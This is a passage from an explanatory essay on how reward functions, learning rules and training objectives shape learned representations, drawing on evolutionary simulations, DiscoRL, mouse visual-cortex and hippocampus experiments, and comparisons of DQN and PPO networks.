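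Without guessing, an individual with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favour it. If guessing is possible, an individual with ten connections fixed correctly and ten left open has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each try, and about a 62 per cent chance of succeeding within 1,000. With only five left open, it needs 32 tries on average, so each additional correct gene gives an advantage. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, evolution found the fully correct individual only when guessing was possible.

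The effect also does not occur when every individual learns the behaviour almost at once, because being born with it then gives very little advantage.

In Ackley and Littman's world, inherited behaviour had a side effect that they called shielding. Once creatures approached food by instinct, those with bad evaluation networks could survive just as well, so selection no longer removed the genes for those networks. Such a creature might walk up to every plant even though its evaluation network rated plants as harmful. An observer who inferred from this behaviour that the network rated plants as good would be wrong, as would one who saw the Brelands' pigs rooting and inferred that rooting earned them food. In 1993 Mitchell and Forrest noted that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in this world or measured its strength, and the 2,000-step trials of Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo were too short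 to do so.

### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues wanted a general definition of a good reward, and proposed one that separates reward from fitness. Fitness, F, is a score for a whole life, such as the number of meals. Reward is what the learner uses to learn along the way. The optimal reward function is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness on average:

r* = the r in R that maximises the average of F(h)

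R is the set of reward functions under consideration. The history h is everything that happens when a particular learner lives in a randomly chosen environment and learns from a reward function r in R. Since h depends on the learner, two learners in the same environments may have different optimal reward functions.

One of their environments is a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and these corners differ from one life to the next. The learner gains a point of fitness for each step on which it is not hungry. Drinking does not add to fitness directly, but the learner cannot eat while thirsty. A meal satisfies its hunger for only one step. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 on each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps on average.

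The learner used Q-learning, a form of TD learning that stores a value for each action in each state. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave one number to every combination of hunger and thirst, and measured fitness over lives of 75,000 steps. These were the rewards in the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

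Many reward functions did better than any that depended on hunger alone, and all the better ones penalised thirst. In the best function, a hungry learner loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty.

A learner with unlimited time would not need the thirst penalty. Even if it were rewarded only for meals, a Q-learning agent would eventually learn that drinking makes later meals possible. But the agent has to walk through several squares between the drink and the meal, and the meal's value has to move back along that route one step at a time, just as value moved back from the juice to the light. The thirst penalty shortens this learning because drinking raises the reward immediately.

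The size of the thirst penalty matters a lot. Ten steps without thirst avoid about 0.4 in penalties, slightly less than the 0.5 reward for a meal. With much larger penalties, learners were thirsty less often but ate too little.

The small negative rewards for hunger probably help too. The learner's values start close to zero, so an action that brings −0.05 soon looks worse than one it hasn't tried, and the learner tries something else. Among the reward functions that gave a positive number for not being hungry and zero for everything else, even the best did very poorly. Singh and colleagues suspect this was because it didn't push the learner to explore in this way.

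In a second environment, food was inside two boxes. The learner had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry learner −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Learners with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes, which an observer might call play, and began eating as soon as food appeared. Learners rewarded only for meals still had to discover how to get food from the boxes.

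In both environments, the optimal reward contained what stayed the same from one life to the next, such as the usefulness of water, and the agent learned what changed, such as where the water was. The results are less informative about representation because Singh and colleagues gave the learner its list of states, so its reward could change the value of a state but not which states it distinguished.

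### Bonuses that cancel out

An engineer who adds a bonus for drinking risks creating an agent that drinks all day. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell identified a kind of bonus that avoids this risk. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the ordinary reward

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from s to s′. The theorem states that this never changes which policy is best. Over a path of three steps, the discounted bonuses are

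[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. In one example, γ is 0.9 and the potentials are 2, 5, 8 and, at the end of the task, 0.

| Step | Bonus | Discounted bonus |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| s₁ to s₂ | 0.9 × 8 − 5 = 2.2 | 1.98 |
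| s₂ to s₃ | 0.9 × 0 − 8 = −8 | −6.48 |
| Total | | −2 |

The bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), or −2, on every route from s₀ to the end, so they can't make a worse route look better. They can still speed up learning, because the agent gets +2.5 for a good first step instead of waiting for the end.

The thirst penalty does not cancel in this way. With a potential of 0.4 for "not thirsty", a learner would gain about 0.4 when it drank and lose 0.4 when its thirst returned. Under Singh and colleagues' reward, it gains 0.04 on every hungry step without thirst and never loses that gain later, which is why too large a penalty can keep a learner at the water. The theorem is about preserving the policy that would be best with unlimited learning, whereas the optimal reward is the one that produces the most fitness for a particular learner in one lifetime, even if it changes which policy is best.

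Ackley and Littman's signal, E(s′) − E(s), has the form of a bonus with γ = 1 and no ordinary reward. A creature that tried to maximise the sum of these signals over its life would get E at the end minus E at the start, whatever it did in between. The signal could still guide their creatures because the learning rule credited each move only with the change right after it.

### How little a genome can specify

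Whatever evolution finds has to be encoded in a genome. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*, Zador (2019) argues that a genome is far too small to list a brain's connections. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, which takes two bits, so the genome can hold at most about 6 billion bits. A human brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or at least 10¹⁴ connections in total. Naming one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. The genome must instead contain rules for growing a brain, such as which types of neuron connect to each other.

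A reward function is small enough to fit easily through the bottleneck. The one for hunger and thirst consists of four numbers. The policy it leads to depends on 864 learned values, one for each combination of six actions, 36 squares and four bodily conditions. Inheriting those values would also be useless to offspring born where the food is in another corner.

Skill is harder to compress than reward. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a compact rule can encode skill. They gave each neuron in a large network a short binary label. A much smaller network, standing in for the genome, took the labels of two neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. For example, a layer that links 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million connections. Ten bits are enough to label each neuron, so the small network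 needs 20 inputs to read two labels. With 50 hidden units and one output, it has only 1,101 adjustable numbers, about 900 times fewer than the connections it encodes.

Shuvaev and colleagues compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude, using a small network to generate each large one. Before any training, the generated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones. They also learned new tasks better on the harder problems, but not on the simple ones. The small network has no room for details that help with only one set of data, so it may keep mainly what is useful more generally.

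This makes it plausible that a genome can encode a skill as well as a reward. But Shuvaev and colleagues fitted the small network with gradients, which indicate whether to raise or lower each number in the network. Natural selection works only through the survival and reproduction of whole animals, so the experiments are stronger evidence that a compact rule can exist than that evolution could produce one.

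### When the learning rule is what the search finds

Singh and colleagues searched for better rewards while keeping Q-learning fixed. A search can also keep the reward and change the rule that uses it to update the agent's weights. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Oh, Hessel and colleagues searched for such a rule in toy environments and found one that also worked to some degree on Atari games. They had not built in value functions, and the search produced an alternative to them.

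*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* five years later, describes a larger version called DiscoRL. It trains a "teacher" network alongside many agents. As an agent plays a game, the teacher takes its actions, rewards and current predictions as input. The teacher then produces targets, which are the action probabilities the agent should have had and the predictions it should have made. The agent's weights are updated to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The search then calculates how a small change in the teacher would have altered the updated agent's reward, and adjusts the teacher to increase that reward. After many rounds, the researchers freeze the teacher and use it to train new agents from scratch.

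| | What the search changes | What stays fixed | What the search maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ackley and Littman | Evaluation network and starting action weights | Learning rule | Nothing explicit; creatures survive and reproduce or die |
| Singh and colleagues | Reward function | Learning rule (Q-learning) | Fitness over a lifetime |
| DiscoRL | Learning rule | Reward (the game's score) | Reward earned by the agents |

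Engineers wrote the scoring of every game DiscoRL trained on, so it does not explain where rewards come from. It bears more on why an animal would have something like TD learning at all.

Oh and colleagues used 57 Atari games to discover a rule called Disco57. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its score on these games as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. Disco57 also worked on games it had not trained on, including NetHack, a dungeon game, and Crafter, a survival game. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using 103 environments and did better.

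The search took a lot of computation. It found the best version of Disco57 after about 600 million steps in each game, or 34 billion in total. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores.

*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) later compared the released rule, Disco103, with DQN, an older hand-designed method that trains a network to estimate future reward. The agents were much smaller than those of Oh and colleagues. On the Atari games, they read the console's memory instead of the picture and trained for 4 million decisions. Each score is the average of five agents.

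| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six tasks. This doesn't contradict the results in *Nature*, which came from large networks with far more training, but it suggests that the discovered rule's advantage depends on conditions similar to those in which the search found it.

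Gaspard also tested whether a rule can develop in games that nobody designed individually. He generated 16 games from random neural networks. Half of the reward depended on whether the agent chose the same action as a random strategy, and half on a random score for the state it reached. After 225 million steps in these games, his rule trained better agents than the untrained teacher did on all 26 games he tested, six of them made by people. It did worse than DQN on all six. He ran the search only once, so luck could have affected the outcome. The random games also give a reward at every step and end after 128 steps, so they may provide little training on delayed rewards.

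The video games are also limited because only one agent learns in each. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) considers teams in which every member is learning. An action that worked before may later fail because a teammate has changed, and rules discovered in single-player games were not developed under those conditions.

### Predictions whose meaning nobody chose

A DiscoRL agent outputs a list of numbers as its predictions, 600 of them in Gaspard's version. Their meaning comes from the targets that the teacher learns to set, and no engineer specifies it. Oh and colleagues found that the predictions contained information about upcoming large rewards and about how uncertain the agent's choice of action would soon be.

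An ordinary value estimate need not distinguish one large reward from several small ones. If discounting is slight, a state that leads to one reward of 10 has about the same value as a state that leads to ten rewards of 1, and a network that estimates only value can represent the two states alike. An agent that also has to predict large rewards must distinguish the two states. Two agents could therefore earn the same score in the same game but represent the game differently because their learning rules require different predictions.

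## Mice that saw the same images with and without reward

Changing the reward or the learning rule can change what a simulated agent has to represent. But an animal's brain may learn a lot about the world just by looking at it, as a chick does when it imprints on its mother without being fed. To measure how much reward adds, researchers need animals that see the same things with and without reward.

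In *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025) compared mice that saw the same images with and without reward. Each mouse ran on a floating ball with its head held still, while screens around it showed a virtual corridor four metres long. Sections of a large photograph covered the walls, for example leaves in one corridor and circles in another. The two corridors appeared in random order, and a sound played at a random point in each.

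One group of mice was thirsty and could get water after the sound, but only in one of the two corridors. After about two weeks, these mice licked in that corridor before any water came. A second group ran through the same corridors for similar periods and heard the same sounds, but never got water there. A third group also ran without getting water, and saw only gratings (patterns of stripes). This group was a control for the effects of running through virtual corridors.

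The researchers tried to give all the mice the same visual experience. The corridor moved at 60 centimetres per second whenever a mouse ran faster than a low threshold speed, and otherwise stood still. They analysed only data from when a mouse was running, which excluded the time rewarded mice spent drinking.

### Counting the neurons that tell two corridors apart

Each recording covered between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons. They lay in the primary visual cortex (V1), where visual signals first reach the cortex, and in the higher visual areas around it. For every neuron, Zhong and colleagues calculated a selectivity index:

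d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₁/2 + σ₂/2)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average activity in the two corridors, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how much the activity varied. A neuron counted as selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Neuron | Average in leaf corridor | Average in circle corridor | σ₁ and σ₂ | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
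| A | 5 | 3.5 | 2 and 3 | 0.6 |
| B before training | 5 | 4.5 | 2 and 3 | 0.2 |
| B after training | 5 | 4.5 | 1 and 1.5 | 0.4 |

Neuron A is selective from the start. Neuron B becomes selective although its averages stay the same, because its activity becomes more consistent.

After training, many more neurons were selective in the medial visual areas, which lie towards the middle of the brain, both in mice that got water and in mice that did not. This increase did not happen in the mice that saw gratings, so running through corridors was not enough to cause it. In V1, the overall share of selective neurons hardly changed in any group.

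The next table gives a P value for each area, which is the probability of a change at least as large as the one measured there if training had no effect.

| Area | Water (4 mice) | No water (9 mice) | Gratings (3 mice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Medial | 0.007 | 0.0003 | 0.32 |
| Lateral | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Anterior | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

Zhong and colleagues write that the anterior areas changed only in rewarded mice, but the change there in unrewarded mice has a P value of 0.02. The researchers did not correct for the number of tests. A simple correction is to divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of areas, four. Only the two medial changes are significant at the resulting threshold of 0.0125.

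The medial result is therefore the most reliable. But these tests compare each group before and after training, and do not compare the size of the change between groups. With only four rewarded mice, reward could have moderately increased the medial change without anyone noticing.

### Leaves or places

A mouse that runs through the same corridor for weeks might learn its layout rather than its images. To test this, the researchers introduced new corridors with other sections of the same photographs. The new leaf corridor had similar leaves in different places.

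The order in which neurons fired in one leaf corridor did not predict their order in the other, in any visual area. This suggests that the neurons responded to the images rather than to position, because neurons that encoded position should have fired in the same order in both corridors.

The researchers also measured how leaf-like the brain's response to a new corridor was. They scored each corridor by taking the average activity of the neurons most selective for the original leaf corridor and subtracting the average for those most selective for the circle corridor. The similarity index is the distance between the new corridor's score and the circle corridor's, minus its distance from the original leaf corridor's, divided by the sum of the two distances. If the original leaf corridor scores 1, the circle corridor −1 and the new leaf corridor 0.6, the index is (1.6 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.6.

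By this index, the new leaf corridor resembled the old leaf corridor, but the new circle corridor did not. Consistent with this, the rewarded mice licked in the new leaf corridor even though it gave no water. But the index also separated leaves from circles in mice that had never been trained, so this broad distinction did not come from reward or from exposure to the corridors.

Training did create a finer distinction. Over another week in which the new leaf corridor gave no water, the rewarded mice stopped licking there. They had more medial neurons that distinguished the two leaf corridors than untrained mice did, and their neural activity in the new corridor was no longer leaf-like along the original line. The same neural changes appeared in the unrewarded mice.

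I think this is the study's best evidence against the claim that a learner's goal determines what it represents. One leaf corridor gave the rewarded mice water and the other did not. Both corridors had the same value for the unrewarded mice, so if those mice had represented only value, they could have treated the two as identical.

### A signal that only rewarded mice had

Zhong and colleagues then searched for activity that depended on reward. They found a group of neurons, mostly in the anterior areas, that became active in the rewarded corridor and stopped firing when the water came. To count such neurons, they compared trials in which the sound came late with trials in which it came early. A neuron that anticipates water should stay active longer when the sound is late. After training, such neurons were more common in the anterior areas of rewarded mice (P = 0.007), but not in those of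 unrewarded mice (P = 0.71).

The signal did not simply reflect licking, because it began to rise several seconds before the first lick and dropped after the sound, when licking increased. In the new leaf corridor, the signal was stronger on trials when the mouse licked, and it faded once the mouse learned that no water came there. Medial neurons showed no clear difference of this kind.

This activity looks more like value than prediction error, as the first section uses those terms, because it lasts until the expected reward arrives. The other mice had no water to predict, so it is unsurprising that they lacked this activity. Still, its presence in the rewarded mice shows that the recordings could detect an effect of reward when there was one.

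### Does looking first make learning faster?

If exposure alone improves the brain's representation of the images, it should help a mouse that later has to choose between them. Engineers train artificial networks on unlabelled data for the same reason. Zhong and colleagues tested this with 23 new mice. Eleven ran through the textured corridors for ten days without reward, seven ran through corridors with gratings, and five had no such pretraining. All of them then spent five days learning a simplified task, with water in the second half of one textured corridor. On the first day the water came whether or not they licked.

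The mice that already knew the textures generally learned faster. One of them began the first day of active training by licking in both corridors and stopped licking in the wrong one after about ten trials. By the fifth day all three groups did well. The table gives the P values for the differences between groups in how well they discriminated the corridors:

| Training day | Textures vs no pretraining | Textures vs gratings | Gratings vs no pretraining |
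|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (free water) | 0.005 | 0.54 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.055 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.51 |

There is fairly good evidence that some kind of pretraining helps, but much weaker evidence that mice must see the same images beforehand. The texture group clearly differed from the gratings group only on the second day, and that difference would not be significant after correcting for five tests. On the first day, the mice that had seen gratings also differed from those without pretraining, so some of the benefit may come from getting used to virtual corridors.

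Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet propose in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model* (2024) that human babies also spend their helpless months learning representations that later help them learn skills faster.

### Rats that explored a maze without food

The idea that animals learn without reward and show it later is much older. In 1930 Tolman and Honzik let hungry rats run through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end and steadily improved. A second group never found food and improved little. A third group found no food until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that on day 12 these rats did as well as those that had found food every day. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the animal does not show what it has learned until it has a reason to use it.

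Simple TD learning cannot explain such a sudden improvement, because it moves value back only one step per run. On a ten-step route, value would reach the start only after ten meals, but the rats improved after one.

A learner could do this if it had already learned which places lead to which. In one version, the successor representation, it stores a number M(s, s′) for each pair of places, which is how often it expects to visit s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less. The value of a place is then

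V(s) = the sum over all places s′ of M(s, s′) × r(s′)

If a rat always walks straight to the end, nine steps from the start, and γ is 0.9, then M for the start and the end is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Once the rat finds food worth 1 there, the value of the start rises from 0 to 0.39 without another run. The rat built M without any reward and needs the reward only to learn which part of M matters.

M also depends on how the animal moved while it explored. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) applies this kind of model to latent learning. It describes an experiment by Karn and Munn in which the design of the unrewarded phase strongly affected how rats later learned in another maze. Some groups only got used to confinement, while another explored the maze and ended each trial where food would later be.

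### How unrewarded were the unrewarded animals?

Tolman and Honzik's rats may have had a small reward even when they found no food. *Tell me why* attributes the slight improvement of the rats that never found food to the mild reward of getting out of the maze.

Zhong and colleagues' mice raise a similar problem, because mice like to run. The researchers replaced the running wheels in the cages with tubes during training, partly to make the mice run longer in the experiment. The corridor also moved when the mouse ran, which may have been engaging. An internal reward for running could have helped the brain to change, but it could not have taught the mice to tell leaves from circles by making one corridor more rewarding, since they could run equally well in both.

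The rewarded mice were also short of water, while the unrewarded mice were not. If thirst made the brain less able to learn about images while reward made it more able, the two effects could cancel out and leave the groups looking alike. That seems unlikely, but a group of thirsty mice that got water only outside the corridors would have ruled it out.

### Reward and the primary visual cortex

Earlier experiments seemed to show that reward does change visual representations. In *Learning Enhances Sensory and Multiple Non-sensory Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*, Poort, Khan and colleagues (2015) recorded the same V1 neurons while mice learned to tell apart two patterns in a virtual corridor, one of which brought a reward. As the mice improved, the patterns became easier to distinguish from the activity of the V1 population. Some neurons became more reliably selective, and others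 became newly selective.

Brain and behaviour could both improve with the days spent in the corridor, so a close match between them does not show that reward caused the change. Zhong and colleagues make this objection to earlier work in general. One of them, Marius Pachitariu, also co-wrote the 2015 study.

The objection is weaker against Henschke, Dylda and colleagues (2020), who included unrewarded mice in *Reward Association Enhances Stimulus-Specific Representations in Primary Visual Cortex*. They showed mice a single grating for 15 minutes a day over five days, with nine mice in each group. Before and after, they tested how V1 neurons responded to gratings at four angles.

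| What the mice did for five days | V1 neurons selective for the repeated grating |
|---|---|
| Learned to get water in a corridor with the grating | More |
| Got water at random places in the corridor | More |
| Ran through the corridor without water | No significant change |
| Watched the grating on one screen without water | Fewer |

Rewarded mice ran 80 per cent of the time and unrewarded mice 34 per cent, so the unrewarded mice would have seen less movement in a corridor that moves only when the mouse runs. But the researchers also tested mice in a corridor that moved whether or not the mouse ran, and there too the neurons changed only with reward. Among mice in the same condition, those that ran more did not show larger changes. Henschke and colleagues still accept that running might have strengthened the effect of reward. Only the rewarded groups were short of water, so thirst is a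 possible explanation here as well.

Random water also increased the number of selective neurons, even though it gave the mice no information about where to lick. In a second phase, five mice ran through two corridors with different gratings and received water in both. The share of V1 neurons that responded to only one of the corridors rose from 13 to 29 per cent. A learner that represented only value would not have needed to distinguish the corridors, except that they also differed in length. Reward seems to have strengthened V1's representation of whatever the mouse was looking at, rather than only the features that predicted reward.

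### Maps that move with the reward

The effect of reward is easier to see in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory and navigation. Its place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location. In *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward*, Sosa, Plitt and Giocomo (2025) recorded place cells while 11 mice ran along a virtual track 450 centimetres long. The mice got sugar water by licking in a hidden 50-centimetre zone, which the researchers moved every few days.

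About 21 per cent of place cells kept firing at the same place on the track after the reward zone moved. Others kept firing at the same distance from the reward. For example, a cell that fired at 50 centimetres when the zone began at 150 would fire at 200 when the zone began at 300. These cells made up 13.7 per cent of place cells at the first move and 19.4 per cent at the last. Some of them fired far from the reward, and their firing often changed before the mouse's behaviour did.

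The walls of the track stayed the same, so the images cannot explain the shift. The mouse's movements explain some of it, since mice slow down and lick near the reward. Sosa and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these influences. Among the reward-relative cells that the model fit well, distance from the reward was the best predictor for 33 per cent and running speed for 21 per cent.

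Experience affects how many cells follow the reward. Qian, Li and Magee (2025), in *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1*, found that in a familiar setting about as many place cells followed the reward as followed the location. When the mice entered a new setting, many cells that had followed the location switched to the reward. Single neurons received both location and reward inputs, and the balance between them was related to which one the cell followed.

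Place cells also tend to cluster near rewards. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) proposes that this happens because a neighbouring area sends the hippocampus signals from neurons that fire just before or just after a reward. *dCA1 cells encode and update contextual place preference* (2026) reports that hippocampal activity reflected which place a mouse preferred even before the researchers introduced a reward, and that the activity map changed when they did.

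### Brain area, task or measure

The results disagree partly because they come from different brain areas. Hippocampal cells that encode the distance to water need information that is not in the pictures on the walls, and so do Zhong and colleagues' anterior neurons. The difference between leaves and circles is in the pictures themselves, and the medial areas' responses to it changed without reward. *Mouse visual cortex areas represent perceptual and semantic features* describes a similar division among visual areas after mice had learned to sort patterns into categories. Neurons in every area became better at separating the patterns, but only those in an area called POR represented the categories better than their responses to the patterns' visual features could explain.

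Results conflict even within the same area, V1. Rewarded mice gained selective V1 neurons in Poort's and Henschke's experiments, but not in Zhong and colleagues'. The task may explain the difference. Henschke's gratings differed only in angle, and many V1 neurons respond to the angle of an edge. Zhong and colleagues chose photographs with equally fine detail, so that mice would have to use more complex features to tell them apart. Learning about such features may mostly change higher areas.

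The setting in which neurons are tested also matters. Zhong and colleagues recorded neurons in the corridors where the mice had learned, whereas Henschke and colleagues ran their main test outside the corridor, on a single screen. Henschke and colleagues also compared the two settings in the mice with two rewarded corridors. How well a neuron distinguished two gratings in the corridor was almost unrelated to how well it did so on the screen (the correlation was 0.08). Testing only one setting would therefore miss many of the neurons that learning had changed in the other.

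## Identical networks trained on different objectives

In the mouse experiments, the rewarded and unrewarded animals also differed in thirst and sometimes in how much they ran. But researchers can give several artificial networks the same design and the same pictures, and change only what each one learns to do.

### A simulated rodent and seven comparison networks

Lindsay, Merel and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *Divergent representations of ethological visual inputs*. They used a simulated rodent that had learned four tasks by reinforcement: crawling out of a valley, jumping over gaps, finding orbs in a maze, and tapping an orb twice with the right pause in between. The rodent saw its surroundings as 64-by-64-pixel pictures, and 38 numbers controlled its body. To compare with the part of its network that processed the pictures, the researchers trained seven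 other networks of the same design on pictures from the rodent's explorations.

| Training | What the network learned to do | Dimensions in the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Help the rodent earn reward in four tasks | 22 |
| Supervised | Predict the reward that followed the picture | 1.3 |
| Supervised | Name the task | 4.3 |
| Supervised | Report the rodent's orientation | 3.7 |
| Supervised | All three of these | 7 |
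| Unsupervised | Reconstruct the picture (autoencoder) | 10.7 |
| Unsupervised | Reconstruct the picture (variational autoencoder) | 8 |
| Unsupervised | Judge whether two pictures were consecutive | 5.3 |

The last column shows how many independent patterns of activity account for 85 per cent of the variation in the layer's 128 units. If all the units rose and fell together, the count would be one.

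Lindsay and colleagues recorded each network's activity at four layers while it processed 2,048 test pictures, then compared the networks using representational similarity analysis across about 2.1 million pairs of pictures. Networks with the same training but different random starting weights had very similar representations. Networks with different training were quite similar in the first recorded layer, but by the last layer many of the correlations between them were close to zero. The network trained by reinforcement differed most from the others on average, especially in the first three recorded layers.

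Its activity was also sparser, meaning that each unit responded to fewer pictures. For a unit with response r to each of n pictures, the measure of sparsity is

s = [1 − (Σr)² / (nΣr²)] / (1 − 1/n)

Given four pictures, a unit scores 0 if it responds equally to all of them, 0.67 if it responds equally to only two, and 1 if it responds to only one. In the reinforcement-trained network, most pairs of pictures produced almost unrelated patterns of activity.

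A network that serves 38 movement controls might need many dimensions. To test this explanation, the researchers trained a network of the same design to copy the rodent's movements from the pictures, and it did very badly. Adding information about the body's position improved the copying, but the network learned to ignore the pictures altogether. The rodent therefore seems to use vision more for longer-term matters, such as which task it is in and where the goal is, than for its next movement. The network that learned to name the task was also one of the most similar to the reinforcement-trained network.

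This experiment did not fully isolate the objective. Lindsay and colleagues used only one network trained by reinforcement, but three of each other kind. The reinforcement network also generated its own pictures as it learned, and it was part of a larger system with a memory and a sense of the body. Untrained networks also had high-dimensional activity in the last layer, so the other kinds of training may have removed dimensions that reinforcement learning left in place.

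### One maze, one reward, two ways of learning

In *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) made a closer comparison, in which even the reward was the same. They built a simulated version of a labyrinth that other researchers had used with mice, with six two-way choices on the route to the goal. The only reward was 1, for reaching the goal. One network learned by DQN, which estimates the value of each action, and the other by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. Both networks saw the maze from above. Each had two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and their architectures differed only in the output layers. Both learned to solve the maze.

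The researchers grouped the positions in the maze in two ways, by their best move and by their equivalence in the structure of the task. Two positions are equivalent if exchanging positions and relabelling moves can turn one into the other without changing any transition or reward. Mathematicians call this kind of mapping a homomorphism.

A grid of two by two squares shows how the groupings differ. The goal is at the top right, and entering it gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. Bumping into a wall leaves the agent where it was. With γ = 0.9, these are the values of each square and of each move, assuming the agent acts as well as possible afterwards:

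| Square | Value | Up | Right | Down | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the goal | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Left of the goal | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Diagonally opposite the goal | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Reflecting the grid along its diagonal swaps the two squares beside the goal and turns "up" into "right" and "down" into "left". The two squares therefore have the same value, and a network that estimates only values can represent them identically. A network that chooses moves must distinguish them, because one requires "up" and the other "right". But it can represent the corner opposite the goal the same way as the square below the goal, since "up" is a best move in both, even though their values differ.

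DQN cannot represent the two squares beside the goal identically, because it has to give "up" the highest value in one and "right" the highest value in the other. It can still represent them as largely alike, with a small difference that determines the move. Halvagal and colleagues therefore measured how similar the representations were, using the cosine of the angle between two patterns of activity.

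In the labyrinth, DQN represented equivalent positions as much more alike than positions in general, but did not do this for positions with the same best move. PPO showed the opposite pattern. Each pattern appeared before the agent's performance peaked.

The two groupings overlap, which could have produced a misleading result. Of every 1,000 pairs of positions, 24 were equivalent, 300 had the same best move, and about 15 were both. Because 62 per cent of the equivalent pairs also shared a best move, DQN was bound to show some similarity between same-move positions, and it did. But only 5 per cent of the same-move pairs were equivalent, so the overlap cannot explain PPO's pattern.

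DQN and PPO also differ in the experience they learn from. DQN learns repeatedly from a store of old experience, while PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. Halvagal and colleagues therefore trained a third network with Deep SARSA, which estimates values as DQN does but learns from its current policy as PPO does. On a smaller maze with four choices, its representation resembled DQN's, so the objective seems to matter more than the source of the experience.

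To help SARSA learn, the researchers added a bonus based on the distance to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this kind of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. It changes the values that SARSA estimates, but positions at the same distance from the goal still have equal values, so the bonus probably did not create the grouping.

Two identical networks given the same reward in the same maze can therefore learn different representations. A learner's "goal" can mean either the reward it receives or its training objective, such as estimating values or improving a policy. In these networks, the reward did not determine the representations, but the training objective had a large effect on them.

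Halvagal and colleagues note that in this maze, grouping positions by value gives the same groups as grouping them by structure. The experiment therefore does not show that DQN learned anything about the maze's structure beyond the value of each position. A maze in which some positions have the same value but are not structurally equivalent could show which grouping DQN learns.

The contrast was also weaker in other tasks. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both networks represented situations with the same action as similar, but only DQN represented mirror-image situations as more alike than random pairs. In the video game Pong, DQN grouped mirror images only weakly, and PPO grouped situations by action only in its later layers.

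### Does the better grouping help in a new game?

Mirror symmetry is common in video games, so a network that represents it might learn a second game faster. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and continued training on a second game. The table compares their scores on the second game with those of agents trained only on that game.

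| Earlier game → new game | DQN without earlier game | DQN with earlier game | PPO without earlier game | PPO with earlier game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong → Breakout | 4.15 | 4.90 | 5.13 | 4.73 |
| Space Invaders → Breakout | 4.15 | 5.45 | 5.13 | 5.06 |
| Breakout → Pong | 11.78 | 12.69 | 2.12 | −1.67 |
| Space Invaders → Pong | 11.78 | 5.89 | 2.12 | −2.05 |
| Breakout → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 19.29 | 15.72 | 15.17 |
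| Pong → Space Invaders | 19.27 | 20.17 | 15.72 | 16.82 |

DQN scored higher with earlier training in five of six cases, and PPO in one. But each score is an average of three runs, and only one of DQN's five gains, the transfer from Space Invaders to Breakout, was larger than the standard deviations of the scores.

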